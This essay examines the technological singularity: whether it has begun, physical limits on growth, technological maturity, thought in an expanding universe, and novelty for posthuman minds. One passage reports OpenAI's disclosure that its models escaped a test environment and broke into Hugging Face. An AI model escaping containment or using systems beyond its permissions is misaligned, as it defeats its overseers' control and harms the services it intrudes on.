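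Automated systems also continue to fail. In October 2025 a fault in software that automatically managed internet addresses for an Amazon database knocked out many websites and apps for much of a day. But a few cases cannot show whether failures are becoming more common, and people now attempt much larger systems than they did in 2007. Vinge wrote in 1998 that some disasters would happen even on the way to a singularity, and he thought changes in programming methods would be a better guide than failures.

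Demand for hardware is more directly connected to Vinge's mechanism. In a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he argued that demand would last as long as programmers could exploit improvements in hardware. By that standard the stall has not begun, because companies have been building data centres on an enormous scale. The economist John Quiggin doubts that customers will pay for them all. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he asks whether the use of computing will grow as fast as its price falls.

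Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which compares the percentage change in the amount people buy with the percentage change in price. Suppose the price of computing halves ten times, to about a thousandth of what it was. With a constant elasticity, total spending stays the same if the elasticity is exactly 1, doubles if it is 1.1, and halves if it is 0.9. Quiggin writes that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

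He describes two possibilities. If superintelligent agents are developed, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise it will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but have little effect on others, so investors will lose most of their money and the data-centre boom will stop. In late November he found the second possibility "a bit more plausible", but added that no one could be sure.

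The second possibility would look like Vinge's stall to an outsider, because demand for hardware would collapse in both. But in Quiggin's version the software works very well in some fields, and it disappoints because it changes so few. So a crash in the data-centre business would not show that Murphy's Counterpoint was true.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some people think the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog in June 2025, in a passage that Fortune quoted, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment." Elon Musk made the same claim on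 X. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

In his 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described a gradual transformation in which people get used to each new ability as it arrives. In this sense a singularity is a period, and people can be in it while daily life seems normal and superintelligence is still to come. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about the lack of a definition. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he called Altman's post self-contradictory and pointed out that Musk had been making similar claims for years.

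Other people used their own definitions. Zahn (2026), in the ABC News report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself. Riemer and Peter (2026), two University of Sydney researchers, used roughly the same definition in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* and argued that he was wrong. According to the summary in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), their reason was that AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. That is mostly true of a single model working alone, but AI already does part of the research that leads to better models. A superhuman mind that never learned anything after its training would also still meet Vinge's definition.

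Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, proposed testing whether AI can set its own goals and sustain itself. At Hugging Face the models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test concerns independence more than intelligence. A superhuman mind might go on doing what people asked, though Vinge doubted it would remain a tool for long.

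*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), published in October, makes the opposite claim. It reprints Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under a new subtitle, which compares superhuman AI to fusion power because both are always 20 years away. Quiggin defines the singularity as a fundamental and "almost instantaneous" change in what it means to be human, caused by AI combined with the re-engineering of bodies and minds. By this definition, it has obviously not happened. The definition is stricter than Kurzweil's own, since Kurzweil denied there would be any real discontinuity.

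Parts of the review are now out of date. In 2005 Quiggin noted that industry plans allowed for perhaps another hundredfold increase in computing power. The largest chips have since gone from hundreds of millions of transistors to more than a hundred billion. His other main point, that progress had been extremely fast in computing but very slow elsewhere, has held up better. He noted that the publisher's copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's day.

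The writer Freddie deBoer makes the same argument in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* against Katherine Dee, who claims that the singularity has already happened and mentions looking at 3D renderings of her unborn children on her phone. DeBoer recalls that he and his partner made three trips for such a scan, driving 45 minutes each way, and got no images because the baby was facing the wrong way each time. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks technology has already transformed ordinary life, but it does not address Vinge's claim, because a superhuman mind could exist for some time before it changed daily life.

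Altman and Quiggin could therefore both be right, since a gradual process might be under way while the sudden transformation of humanity remains distant or never comes. Neither uses Vinge's definition. By December 2026 AI systems had surpassed nearly everyone in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but not in every intellectual and creative dimension, so the singularity in Vinge's sense had not occurred.

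The writer Mark Pesce (2026) calls the present "peri-singular", a more exact word for what Altman seems to be describing. It means a run-up of indefinite length in which people feel more and more overwhelmed. Vinge once called Pesce a gradualist for expecting a long run-up, but he accepted that in a soft takeoff people might argue about exactly when the transition began and ended. He thought this would be most open to argument if the superhuman being turned out to be humanity together with its networks and databases.

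## Whether progress would continue or level off in a posthuman civilisation

Vinge hoped superhuman minds would carry progress past the point where human minds stop. Progress might then continue forever, or it might level off at a much higher plateau after one enormous burst. In the second case, the singularity would separate two long eras of slow change.

Growth in resources, technology and knowledge may not all level off together. People ran out of new continents to settle long ago but kept inventing things, and a civilisation that had perfected its technology might still have theorems to prove.

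### How long growth in resources can last

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out how long ordinary economic growth could continue. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

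Robin Hanson had made the same argument with a faster growth rate. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, he calculated that if output doubled every fifteen years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

Growing by a factor of 3 × 10^70 takes about 234 doublings at any speed, so faster growth only brings the limit closer.

| Output doubles every | Time for 234 doublings |
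|---|---|
| 35 years | 8,200 years |
| 15 years | 3,500 years |
| Year | 234 years |
| Month | 20 years |
| Two weeks | 9 years |

The growth rate in the last row is roughly what Hanson once estimated for the next growth mode after industry. In nine years even light would not get far beyond the nearest stars, so an economy growing that fast would be limited to the solar system's roughly 10^57 atoms. After about seven years, its output per atom would equal that of today's entire world economy. Near-vertical growth that depends on matter must therefore be brief.

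Energy sets a closer limit. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it rises tenfold every century. At that rate, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. Within 2,500 years people would need the energy output of the whole galaxy.

A civilisation could escape the heat by moving into space, but this would not keep its growth exponential. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, point out that because nothing travels faster than light, the matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, the volume grows by 3/t each year. That is 2 per cent after 150 years, 0.3 per cent after a thousand, and 0.003 per cent after a hundred thousand. Stars are unevenly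 spread, so the supply of matter would grow unevenly, but this doesn't change the long-run result.

The plateau might not be comfortable. In Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009), the economy eventually grows more slowly than the population could. Average income would then fall unless something limited population growth.

### Whether value can grow without more matter

Economic output measures what people value, and a valuable thing can contain very little matter. A phone, for example, already does the work of a camera, a map and a shelf of records. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2009), objected to Hanson that growth could continue for ever in virtual reality. He argued that although we can't all be emperor of an infinite universe, each of us could rule a simulated one, and hardly anyone would mind if it was inaccurate at the microscopic level.

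Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* takes up this objection. Suppose the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy was a person living a whole year of such seconds. The total would be about 3 × 10^78 times present output, and growth of 2 per cent a year would reach it in 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to become 20 billion times better.

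Hanson argued that value would level off because each new story, picture or theorem would have close substitutes among billions of older ones, so having it would make people little better off. He didn't claim that people would run out of new ones, because the number of possible combinations is far too large.

Both replies seem right about beings like us, but a posthuman civilisation might contain other kinds of minds. Hanson conceded that someone could create minds that draw ever more value from ever rarer discoveries, but he doubted that competition would produce them. He thought that people value rare things partly because finding them shows off useful abilities, and that these abilities have limits.

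Sandberg and Manheim argue that value is finite for any physical mind. The space that a civilisation could reach in 100,000 years can hold at most about 10^134 bits of information, so no mind in it could record a value with more than about 3 × 10^133 digits. This limit is much too high to matter, since value growing at 2 per cent a year would take around 10^135 years to reach it. But if the only thing that grew was the number a mind recorded for its own wealth, nobody else would call that progress.

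In another, more telling calculation, they suppose that the galaxy's entire mass is turned into people, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year for 100,000 years. Even then, the average annual return on the resources people have today is only about 0.3 per cent.

### Technological maturity

Technology could keep improving after resources stopped growing, but it may also have a limit. Bostrom calls the state near that limit technological maturity, in which a civilisation has attained nearly all the technological capability that is physically possible.

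Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), gives a reason to expect that progress might eventually level off. It holds that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, a civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. What the civilisation researches first affects when each capability arrives, but not whether it does. Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could fail. A technology might be possible but too difficult to develop however long anyone tried, or a civilisation might never get round to developing one that it could have.

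Some technologies are already close to their limits. A large electrical generator turns about 99 per cent of the mechanical energy it receives into electricity, so no later inventor, however intelligent, can raise its output by much more than 1 per cent. Hanson expects technologies in almost every field to approach their limits. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he accepts that there would always be more designs to search, but thinks useful improvements would come at an "astronomically slower" rate. He expects designs for social and artistic purposes to reach their limits too, perhaps a bit later.

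The weak point in the argument that progress would level off is that nobody knows how many important capabilities there are. In 1800 a list of them would have included faster ships and a cure for tuberculosis, but nobody would have thought of reading a genome. Engineers can calculate how far a generator is from perfection because they know exactly what it is for, but they can't do this for purposes that no one has thought of yet.

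Life would go on after a civilisation reached technological maturity. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a world in which superintelligence has arrived safely and made human labour obsolete. Nobody needs to do anything for practical reasons, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", but people still have lives to fill. Technology would no longer cause historical change, just as it did not for most of prehistory, when people could expect to die with the same tools their grandparents had used.

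This slowdown is part of the inflection-point reading of the singularity, which Sandberg described. On his S-curve, the singularity is the moment when people know half of everything there is to know. The curve is symmetrical, so if it took 400 years to get from a tenth to a half, it would take another 400 years from the halfway point to reach nine-tenths, and about 840 to reach 99 per cent. Superhuman minds could shorten these times, but on this reading they would only approach the same limit sooner. The calculation works only if the total is finite and fixed, which is much more doubtful for knowledge than for useful devices.

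### The track hypothesis

Bostrom's track hypothesis, on which the first superintelligence takes its values from its makers, contains another reason why change might stop. The world might settle into whatever state those values favoured, and nobody would then have a reason to alter it. The argument has four steps:

1. The people who create the first superintelligence give it their fundamental values.
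2. It has no reason to change those values, because judged by them, a change would make the future worse.
3. Its technology is so advanced that it can rearrange the world almost as it likes.
4. It therefore moves the world towards the arrangement that contains as much as possible of what it values, and keeps it there.

Bostrom thought there were fairly few plausible values for a posthuman civilisation, roughly those that influential people would hold at the time, and that each would set a course that events would follow to the end. If the civilisation valued only pleasure, for example, it would gradually turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure.

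On this reading, the singularity would end historical change, even if physical activity went on for billions of years. Most of what historians write about happens because people want different things, change their minds, or get results they didn't intend. A superintelligence of this kind would have no rivals, would not change its mind, and would rarely get results it didn't intend. The choice of its values would be the last historical event, and settling other galaxies would only repeat the result.

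The hypothesis holds only if one set of values prevails. Bostrom suspected that there would not be several independent powers. If there were, the outcome would depend on bargaining and conflict between them, and might keep shifting.

It also needs the values to have a settled meaning. The text of the American Constitution has changed rather little in two centuries, but judges have read it in very different ways as new cases arose. A superintelligence told to maximise something easily counted would have less room to reinterpret its goal than one told to do what is good.

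Even if every step of the argument is correct, the final state need not be static. A civilisation that valued discovery above everything else would keep making discoveries for as long as it could. Bostrom's example makes the end of history look inevitable partly because pleasure doesn't require anything new to happen. Under the hypothesis, the makers' values could end historical change, but whether they would depends on what those values were.

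### Thinking for ever on a finite supply of energy

A civilisation that wanted to continue indefinitely would have to survive after the stars burned out. The physicist Freeman Dyson concluded in *Time Without End* (1979) that it could, assuming that the universe would expand for ever and that life could adapt to the cold. Under his scaling rule, a creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy.

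Waste heat is a difficulty because at half the temperature, the creature produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate. If it sleeps half the time but radiates all the time, it produces an eighth as much heat on average, which it can get rid of. The table shows one schedule that meets his conditions, with every quantity relative to the first stage.

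| Stage | Temperature | Share of time awake | Length | Thoughts | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 16 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | About 1 million | 1 | 1/1,024 |

The creature has the same number of thoughts in every stage, so over infinitely many stages it has infinitely many. Its total energy use never exceeds 2 units. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* calls this combination of infinite computation and finite energy "Dyson's condition". Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

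A mind could think forever and still stop making progress. Bostrom observed that a closed system with finitely many possible states must eventually either stop changing or repeat itself. This could take extremely long, since a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 states, and a machine that went through a billion billion of them every second would need over 10^275 years to go through them all. Given infinite time, though, a mind with a fixed memory would eventually have only thoughts it had already had. Dyson therefore needed a memory that could keep growing. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, he proposed to store information in the angles between objects such as stars, which works only if there is no upper limit on the system's entropy, and so on the number of states it can be in.

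### What dark energy does to Dyson's argument

Dyson assumed that the expansion of the universe was slowing down. In 1998 astronomers found that it was speeding up, and they attributed this to dark energy, which in the simplest theory has the same density everywhere and at all times. A year later, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman worked out what this meant for life and concluded that no civilisation could think for ever.

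In a universe with constant dark energy, each observer has a horizon, about 18 billion light years away by their estimate, and nothing new can arrive from beyond it. The energy available to a civilisation is therefore finite. The horizon also gives off extremely faint heat, which sets a minimum temperature of roughly 10^-30 kelvin. A creature that started at human body temperature could halve its temperature a little over a hundred times before reaching this minimum. After that, the energy it needed for each thought would stop falling, and Dyson's sum would no longer converge.

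Krauss and Starkman thought Dyson's plan would fail even without dark energy. They argued that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy however the universe expands. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses some power and will eventually break. They considered computers that give off almost no heat, but a mind with finite memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasing uses energy. In any case, a finite supply of information allows only finitely many different computations.

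Other physicists have disputed parts of this, especially the claim about universes without dark energy. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes the question as controversial, but the outlook as worse with dark energy than without it. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* accepts that no civilisation can last for ever and asks whether a dying one could send messages to others. Overbye (2002), in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*, reported that even Dyson now admitted the outcome was uncertain.

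If dark energy weakens with time, the minimum temperature would keep falling, and *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* found that life could last indefinitely in some universes of this kind. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI survey, which maps millions of galaxies, reported hints, but not conclusive evidence, that dark energy is weakening.

Even if the pessimistic answer is right, a civilisation would have a great deal of time. At the minimum temperature, the energy in the Sun's mass would in principle be enough to erase about 10^100 bits. The civilisation's resources would almost stop growing long before it ran out of possible thoughts.

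### Whether knowledge has a last stage

Dyson hoped for more than survival. He wrote that if his view of the future was correct, "there will always be new things happening, new information coming in", and physics and astronomy would be as inexhaustible as Gödel had shown mathematics to be.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no civilisation could ever finish mathematics. When a consistent set of axioms leaves some truth of arithmetic unproved, a mathematician can add that truth as a new axiom, but the larger set leaves another truth unproved, and so on without end.

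But this doesn't guarantee that the later discoveries would be worth making. One statement the axioms can never prove is, in effect, that they don't contradict one another. A civilisation could keep adding statements like this for a million years and learn nothing that interested it. There may also be an endless supply of deep and surprising theorems, but Gödel didn't prove that. And if Krauss and Starkman are right, a civilisation could write down only finitely many proofs.

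David Deutsch argued more broadly in *The Beginning of Infinity* that every good explanation raises new problems, so solving problems never uses them up. Newton's theory explained the tides and the orbits of the planets, but not how gravity could act instantly across empty space. Einstein's theory removed that difficulty and introduced others, including what happens at the centre of a black hole, where the theory breaks down. Since any theory may contain unnoticed errors, nobody could ever be justified in declaring science complete. The physicist Albert Michelson said in 1894 that scientists had probably discovered most of the great underlying principles, and relativity and quantum theory followed within about thirty years.

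Deutsch is right that nobody could know science was finished, but it might still be finished. A civilisation could have the correct fundamental theory and spend a billion years looking for a mistake in it without finding one. Deutsch would answer that the civilisation could still ask why the universe obeys that theory and not another. This is a real question, but it may have no answer that anyone could find.

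The argument is stronger for subjects that a civilisation creates itself. Economists study markets and critics study novels, and markets and novels didn't exist until people made them. If posthumans kept creating new kinds of institutions and art, they would have more to explain even after they had completed physics.

Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* makes a similar argument about inventions. Some economists say the great inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electric power and cars, could only happen once. The article replies that this is true of every invention, and that there will be more to invent as long as people have problems to solve. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks invention is ending now, but it works less well against Hanson or Bostrom, because a mature civilisation might have unmet desires that no possible technology could satisfy.

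Bostrom and Deutsch could both be right, since people can have a capability without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. A posthuman civilisation might likewise gain every important capability and still have a great deal left to explain.

### Kurzweil's sixth epoch

Ray Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, when "the universe wakes up", intelligence spreads outwards from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows.

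Kurzweil's sixth epoch looks like an end point because he listed no seventh, and it would end the growth in computing power on which he bases his forecasts. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A present-day processor of about that weight performs roughly 10^15. The difference is about 120 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, computing power per kilogram would have to level off within about 240 years. After that, a civilisation could get more computing power only by acquiring more matter, at the slow rate that the speed of light allows.

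A posthuman civilisation also could not wake the whole universe if dark energy stays constant. Even a ship that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only about a twentieth of the volume that astronomers can now observe. Krauss and Starkman calculated that after a little more than two trillion years, nobody here would be able to detect anything outside our local supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way. A civilisation that had spread beyond the supercluster would break up into separate civilisations that could never hear from one another again.

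A civilisation that has filled all the matter within reach with intelligence may still have new things to think about. Human brains have not grown in the last hundred thousand years, yet almost everything that people call history happened in that time, as people's knowledge and ways of living together changed. Saturation would be an end point only if computing power was what mattered about the earlier epochs. Kurzweil doesn't seem to have thought so, since he also expected intelligence to bring more creativity and beauty.

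### What the answer depends on

The disagreement comes down to a few premises, and most of them affect only one kind of progress.

| Premise | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing travels faster than light | Growth in resources slows sharply within thousands of years at most | Growth in resources could last much longer |
| Posthumans, like people, gain little from a discovery that resembles earlier ones | Economic growth slows too | Value could grow long after resources stop |
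| The important technological capabilities are finite in number and not too hard to reach | Technology levels off | Invention goes on |
| Every explanation raises new problems | Knowledge grows until energy or memory runs out | Science can be finished |
| Dark energy stays constant | Thought ends eventually, though perhaps unimaginably late | Thought might continue for ever |
| One fixed set of values takes control | Historical change ends, unless those values favour change | Conflict and changes of mind continue |

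The first premise is about as secure as anything in physics, so endless growth in the ordinary economic sense is very unlikely. The premise about dark energy determines whether change could last forever, but it matters little when comparing a posthuman era with the few thousand years of recorded history. Trillions of years could pass between the slowing of resource growth and the end of usable energy. Whether much would happen in that time depends mainly on what remains to be explained and what the people or machines in charge want.

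## Creativity and novelty after the singularity

Vinge expected more creativity after the singularity as well as more intelligence. In his September 2005 talk, he described the essential change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". Whether new things would keep appearing depends on what counts as new, and to whom. A civilisation could have plenty left to explain and still offer little that is new to those who live in it.

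### New to a mind, to a civilisation, or in kind

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. No one had managed to prove it in more than three hundred years. He wrote down the cubes, took the differences between neighbours, and then took the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He discovered that repeating this with nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1. Mathematicians had known this for centuries, but it was new to him, and he thinks that finding it himself helped him understand the subject much better later.

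The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. She also described different ways of reaching new ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does.
- Exploratory creativity finds something that existing rules allow but nobody has noticed, such as a new chess opening.
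- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new geometries.

Only transformational creativity produces something new in kind, but the result need not be new to the world. A child who first accepts that numbers can be less than zero has changed the rules of her own thinking, even though other people already knew this. Work can also be new to the world without being transformational, as when a composer writes another waltz that follows the existing rules.

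The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that changing the rules is also a way of exploring a larger space, the space of possible rules. If he is right, whether something is new in kind depends on how much of that larger space a mind already knows. A posthuman who had always known every consistent geometry might see nothing revolutionary in mathematicians' move to non-Euclidean geometry. To surprise itself in the same way, it would have to change rules that people may not know exist.

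### The repeating tape loop

Vinge raised the problem of running out of novelty in 1993, while describing the best future he could imagine, in which people live as long as the universe does. He thought a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" within a few thousand years.

Taken literally, this claim is wrong by an enormous margin. Bostrom observed that a closed system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself or stop changing. But a memory of N bits has 2^N states, so a machine needs only log2(T) bits to avoid repetition for T steps. The table assumes a machine that takes 10^15 steps a second, and compares the memory it needs to avoid repetition with the memory it would need to keep a diary of only one bit a second.

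| Length of life | Bits needed to avoid repetition | Bits needed for the diary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 85 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 1 million years | 95 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 1 billion years | 105 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 1 trillion years | 115 | 3 × 10^19 |

A machine that only has to avoid repeating itself needs just ten more bits of memory to run a thousand times longer, but a record of its history would become a thousand times longer.

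Vinge's claim about repetition makes more sense if it is about resemblance. After a few thousand years, a person's conversations, holidays and love affairs might all be slight variations on earlier ones, even though no two were identical. Avoiding exact repetition is not enough to make a life interesting, since even an odometer with enough digits could run for a trillion years without showing the same number twice.

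People also take in new experiences from the world around them. In a changing world, a mind of fixed capacity would keep meeting new things, but it would have to forget old ones to make room. It might discover chess every ten thousand years and be delighted each time. Its life would always seem new to it, and only somebody who had kept a record would see that it was repeating like a tape loop.

To forget nothing, a mind would need memory that grew in proportion to its age. *True Immortality*, a 1999 mailing-list message, proposed storing memories as light sent back and forth between distant stations. Two stations a light year apart, each sending 10^15 bits a second, would have about 6 × 10^22 bits in transit at any moment. That is about two thousand times the longest diary in the table, although recalling something could take up to two years. The message compared the system to a circular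 recording tape. Vinge had used a similar image, a repeating tape loop, to describe what a mind of fixed capacity would resemble after a few thousand years.

Staying alive might take fewer resources than remembering. According to *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, a person who keeps backup copies of themselves in different places has some chance of surviving forever even if the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of time. Suppose disasters destroy each copy with probability one half in every period, and the survivors then replace the lost ones. With 2·log2(t) copies in period t, the chance of losing them all is 1/t². Ignoring rounding, the chance of getting through every period from the second onwards is one half. By the millionth period, the person would need only about 40 copies. This works only if the disasters are independent, so one large enough to destroy every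 copy would defeat it.

Vinge's solution was for the mind to grow, but he thought this created another problem. He doubted that a mind that had become great enough would feel much kinship with its original self when it looked back. It would still include everything the original had been, but so much more that he compared the change to new life growing gradually out of old.

How serious this is depends on how fast the mind grows. If memory grows only in proportion to age, the first century makes up 1 per cent of what a ten-thousand-year-old remembers. Many seventy-year-olds feel little kinship with themselves at three, but they don't usually think that the child has died. If the mind doubled in size every century, however, the original would be about one part in 10^30 after ten thousand years, and it is hard to see why the later being would care about it in particular.

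In his Fun Theory posts of 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that if minds need exponentially more resources to keep their lives worthwhile, even a galaxy will sustain them for only thousands of years. A 1.4-kilogram brain that doubled in mass every century would weigh as much as the Milky Way after about 14,000 years.

### Whether interest would run out

Yudkowsky asked whether the universe has enough fun to fill a very long life. He thought that much of the fun in life comes from learning, and that learning uses up fun because nobody can have the same insight twice. Quick learners use it up sooner, since they notice earlier that two puzzles are the same. But more intelligent minds can also understand more. Yudkowsky thought humans have more kinds of fun available than chimpanzees do, by a much larger factor than the difference in brain size. If that pattern continues, a mind that grows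 will gain new sources of fun faster than it exhausts old ones.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had developed a similar idea into a formula. He holds that people find something interesting while they are learning to describe it more briefly. If h is everything a mind has observed so far, and C(h) is the number of bits it needs to store h, then

interest = C_before(h) − C_after(h)

where "before" and "after" refer to a moment of learning.

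A million-bit recording of pure noise is boring because nobody can shorten it. A recording of a million zeros is also boring once a mind has shortened it to almost nothing, which takes no time. A recording of the first million binary digits of pi looks like noise until somebody recognises it and can replace nearly all of it with a short formula, and almost all the interest comes at that moment.

Schmidhuber's formula implies that any fixed set of observations contains a limited amount of interest, equal to its original length minus the length of its shortest possible description. Greater intelligence helps a mind reach this total sooner but doesn't increase it. A posthuman that had completed physics might get very little from watching another star form, so it would have to find interest in things it or others had made. But it could rarely be certain that it had exhausted anything, because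 mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine whether a description is the shortest possible.

The formula explains curiosity better than it explains enjoyment, because people still enjoy a favourite song long after they can predict every note. It also counts every saved bit equally, so a pattern in a telephone directory could be as interesting as a pattern in a friend's behaviour.

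Yudkowsky cited the Busy Beaver problem as an inexhaustible source of insights. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with n internal states can take before it stops. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for five is 47,176,870. No single program can find all the answers, so somebody would always need new ideas to get further. As with Gödel's theorem, this guarantees an endless supply of problems, but not that anyone would want to work on them.

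Yudkowsky also argued that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire for novelty. Suppose an agent can play either of two games, worth 5 and 7 points a round, and wants only as many points as possible. It will try both until it is confident which is better, and then play that one forever. People, by contrast, get bored with one level of a video game, even if the background changes colour, but they don't get bored with breathing. He thought this pattern of boredom was a complicated human value that most possible minds would lack. If he was right, a superintelligence might search for the best possible experience and then fill the galaxy with copies of it.

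The Australian novelist Greg Egan imagined something similar happening to a person. In *Permutation City* (1994), a character called Peer lives as software and can edit his own desires. He makes himself completely absorbed in one activity until a program replaces it with another, chosen at random. At one point he has carved more than 162,000 table legs and is thoroughly content.

Yudkowsky objected that Peer learns nothing from making his hundred-thousandth table leg. Peer has no complaint, so anyone who thinks his life has gone wrong must believe that a life can be too repetitive even if the person living it is never bored.

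In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that people at technological maturity could control their mental states and switch boredom off. He then asks whether their lives would be interesting in a more objective sense. He suggests that if interest comes from fundamental discoveries, the best part of life is over very early. Babies find out that there is an outside world, that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking, and that other people have minds. It is hard to think of a comparable discovery that an adult could make.

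But hardly any adults envy babies for making more fundamental discoveries. Most people find a marriage or a career more interesting than learning as a baby that a ball can roll behind a sofa, even though neither involves many discoveries as basic as the existence of other people. So Bostrom's comparison could equally show that fundamental discovery is only a small part of what makes a life interesting. Life in a civilisation that had made all its fundamental discoveries might still be interesting, as adult life is.

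### Endless science and new kinds of art

Damien Broderick was more optimistic about very long lives. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he predicted that science would be one of the great diversions of an endless future, along with the classic arts and entirely new ones, for ordinary people as well as exceptional ones. Few people now take up the violin or learn serious mathematics in middle age, and Broderick blamed this largely on life being short. Someone who expected to live for centuries in good health would have less reason to think it was too late to start.

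Broderick allowed that a person might take part in discovery "if only as an informed spectator". That may be enough for somebody who wants to learn things that are new to her. People now alive could spend many lifetimes learning what others already know, and superhuman scientists would add to that knowledge. But being a spectator would not be enough for somebody who wants to be the first to discover something.

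Ray Kurzweil expected people to become more creative themselves. In a 2014 TED talk, he argued that a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, had allowed our ancestors to invent language, art and science. He predicted that people would connect their brains to additional neocortex in the cloud, where the skull would not limit its size, and that culture would make another such leap.

Extra brain capacity was probably necessary for art, but it can't have been sufficient. Long-finned pilot whales have about twice as many neurons in the neocortex as people do, and nobody has found anything like human art among them. Human brains also reached roughly their present size long before people made most of the art that archaeologists have found.

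Still, greater mental capacity might lead to art that is new in kind. A listener today can recognise a theme when it returns half an hour later in a symphony. A mind that could hold a thousand hours of music in its attention might enjoy a theme that returned after a month. Such a mind would have rules to break that no human composer could use, even if human artists were running out of them, as Stent thought.

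In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 virtual artists with reputations of their own would be emerging in all the arts. His forecast was a few years early. In 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a band whose music came from AI, attracted more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Its songs sounded much like 1970s rock, so in Boden's terms they combined familiar material in new ways without changing any rules.

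In *Accelerando* (2005), the British novelist Charles Stross imagined a future in which invention speeds up but people no longer benefit. Posthuman minds dismantle the inner planets to build computers and run a system called Economics 2.0. Humans can't take part in it without altering their minds so much that little of the original person remains, and many of those who refuse end up living around Saturn. Economics 2.0 may produce more new things in a day than people did in all their history, but the people around Saturn can't experience them as new because they can't understand them. If the minds that run the system have no experiences, then nobody experiences them as new.

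### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have begun to face a mild version of this problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of manuscripts by an unpublished model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the set contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of computing on average. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or one for every 17 problems it tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

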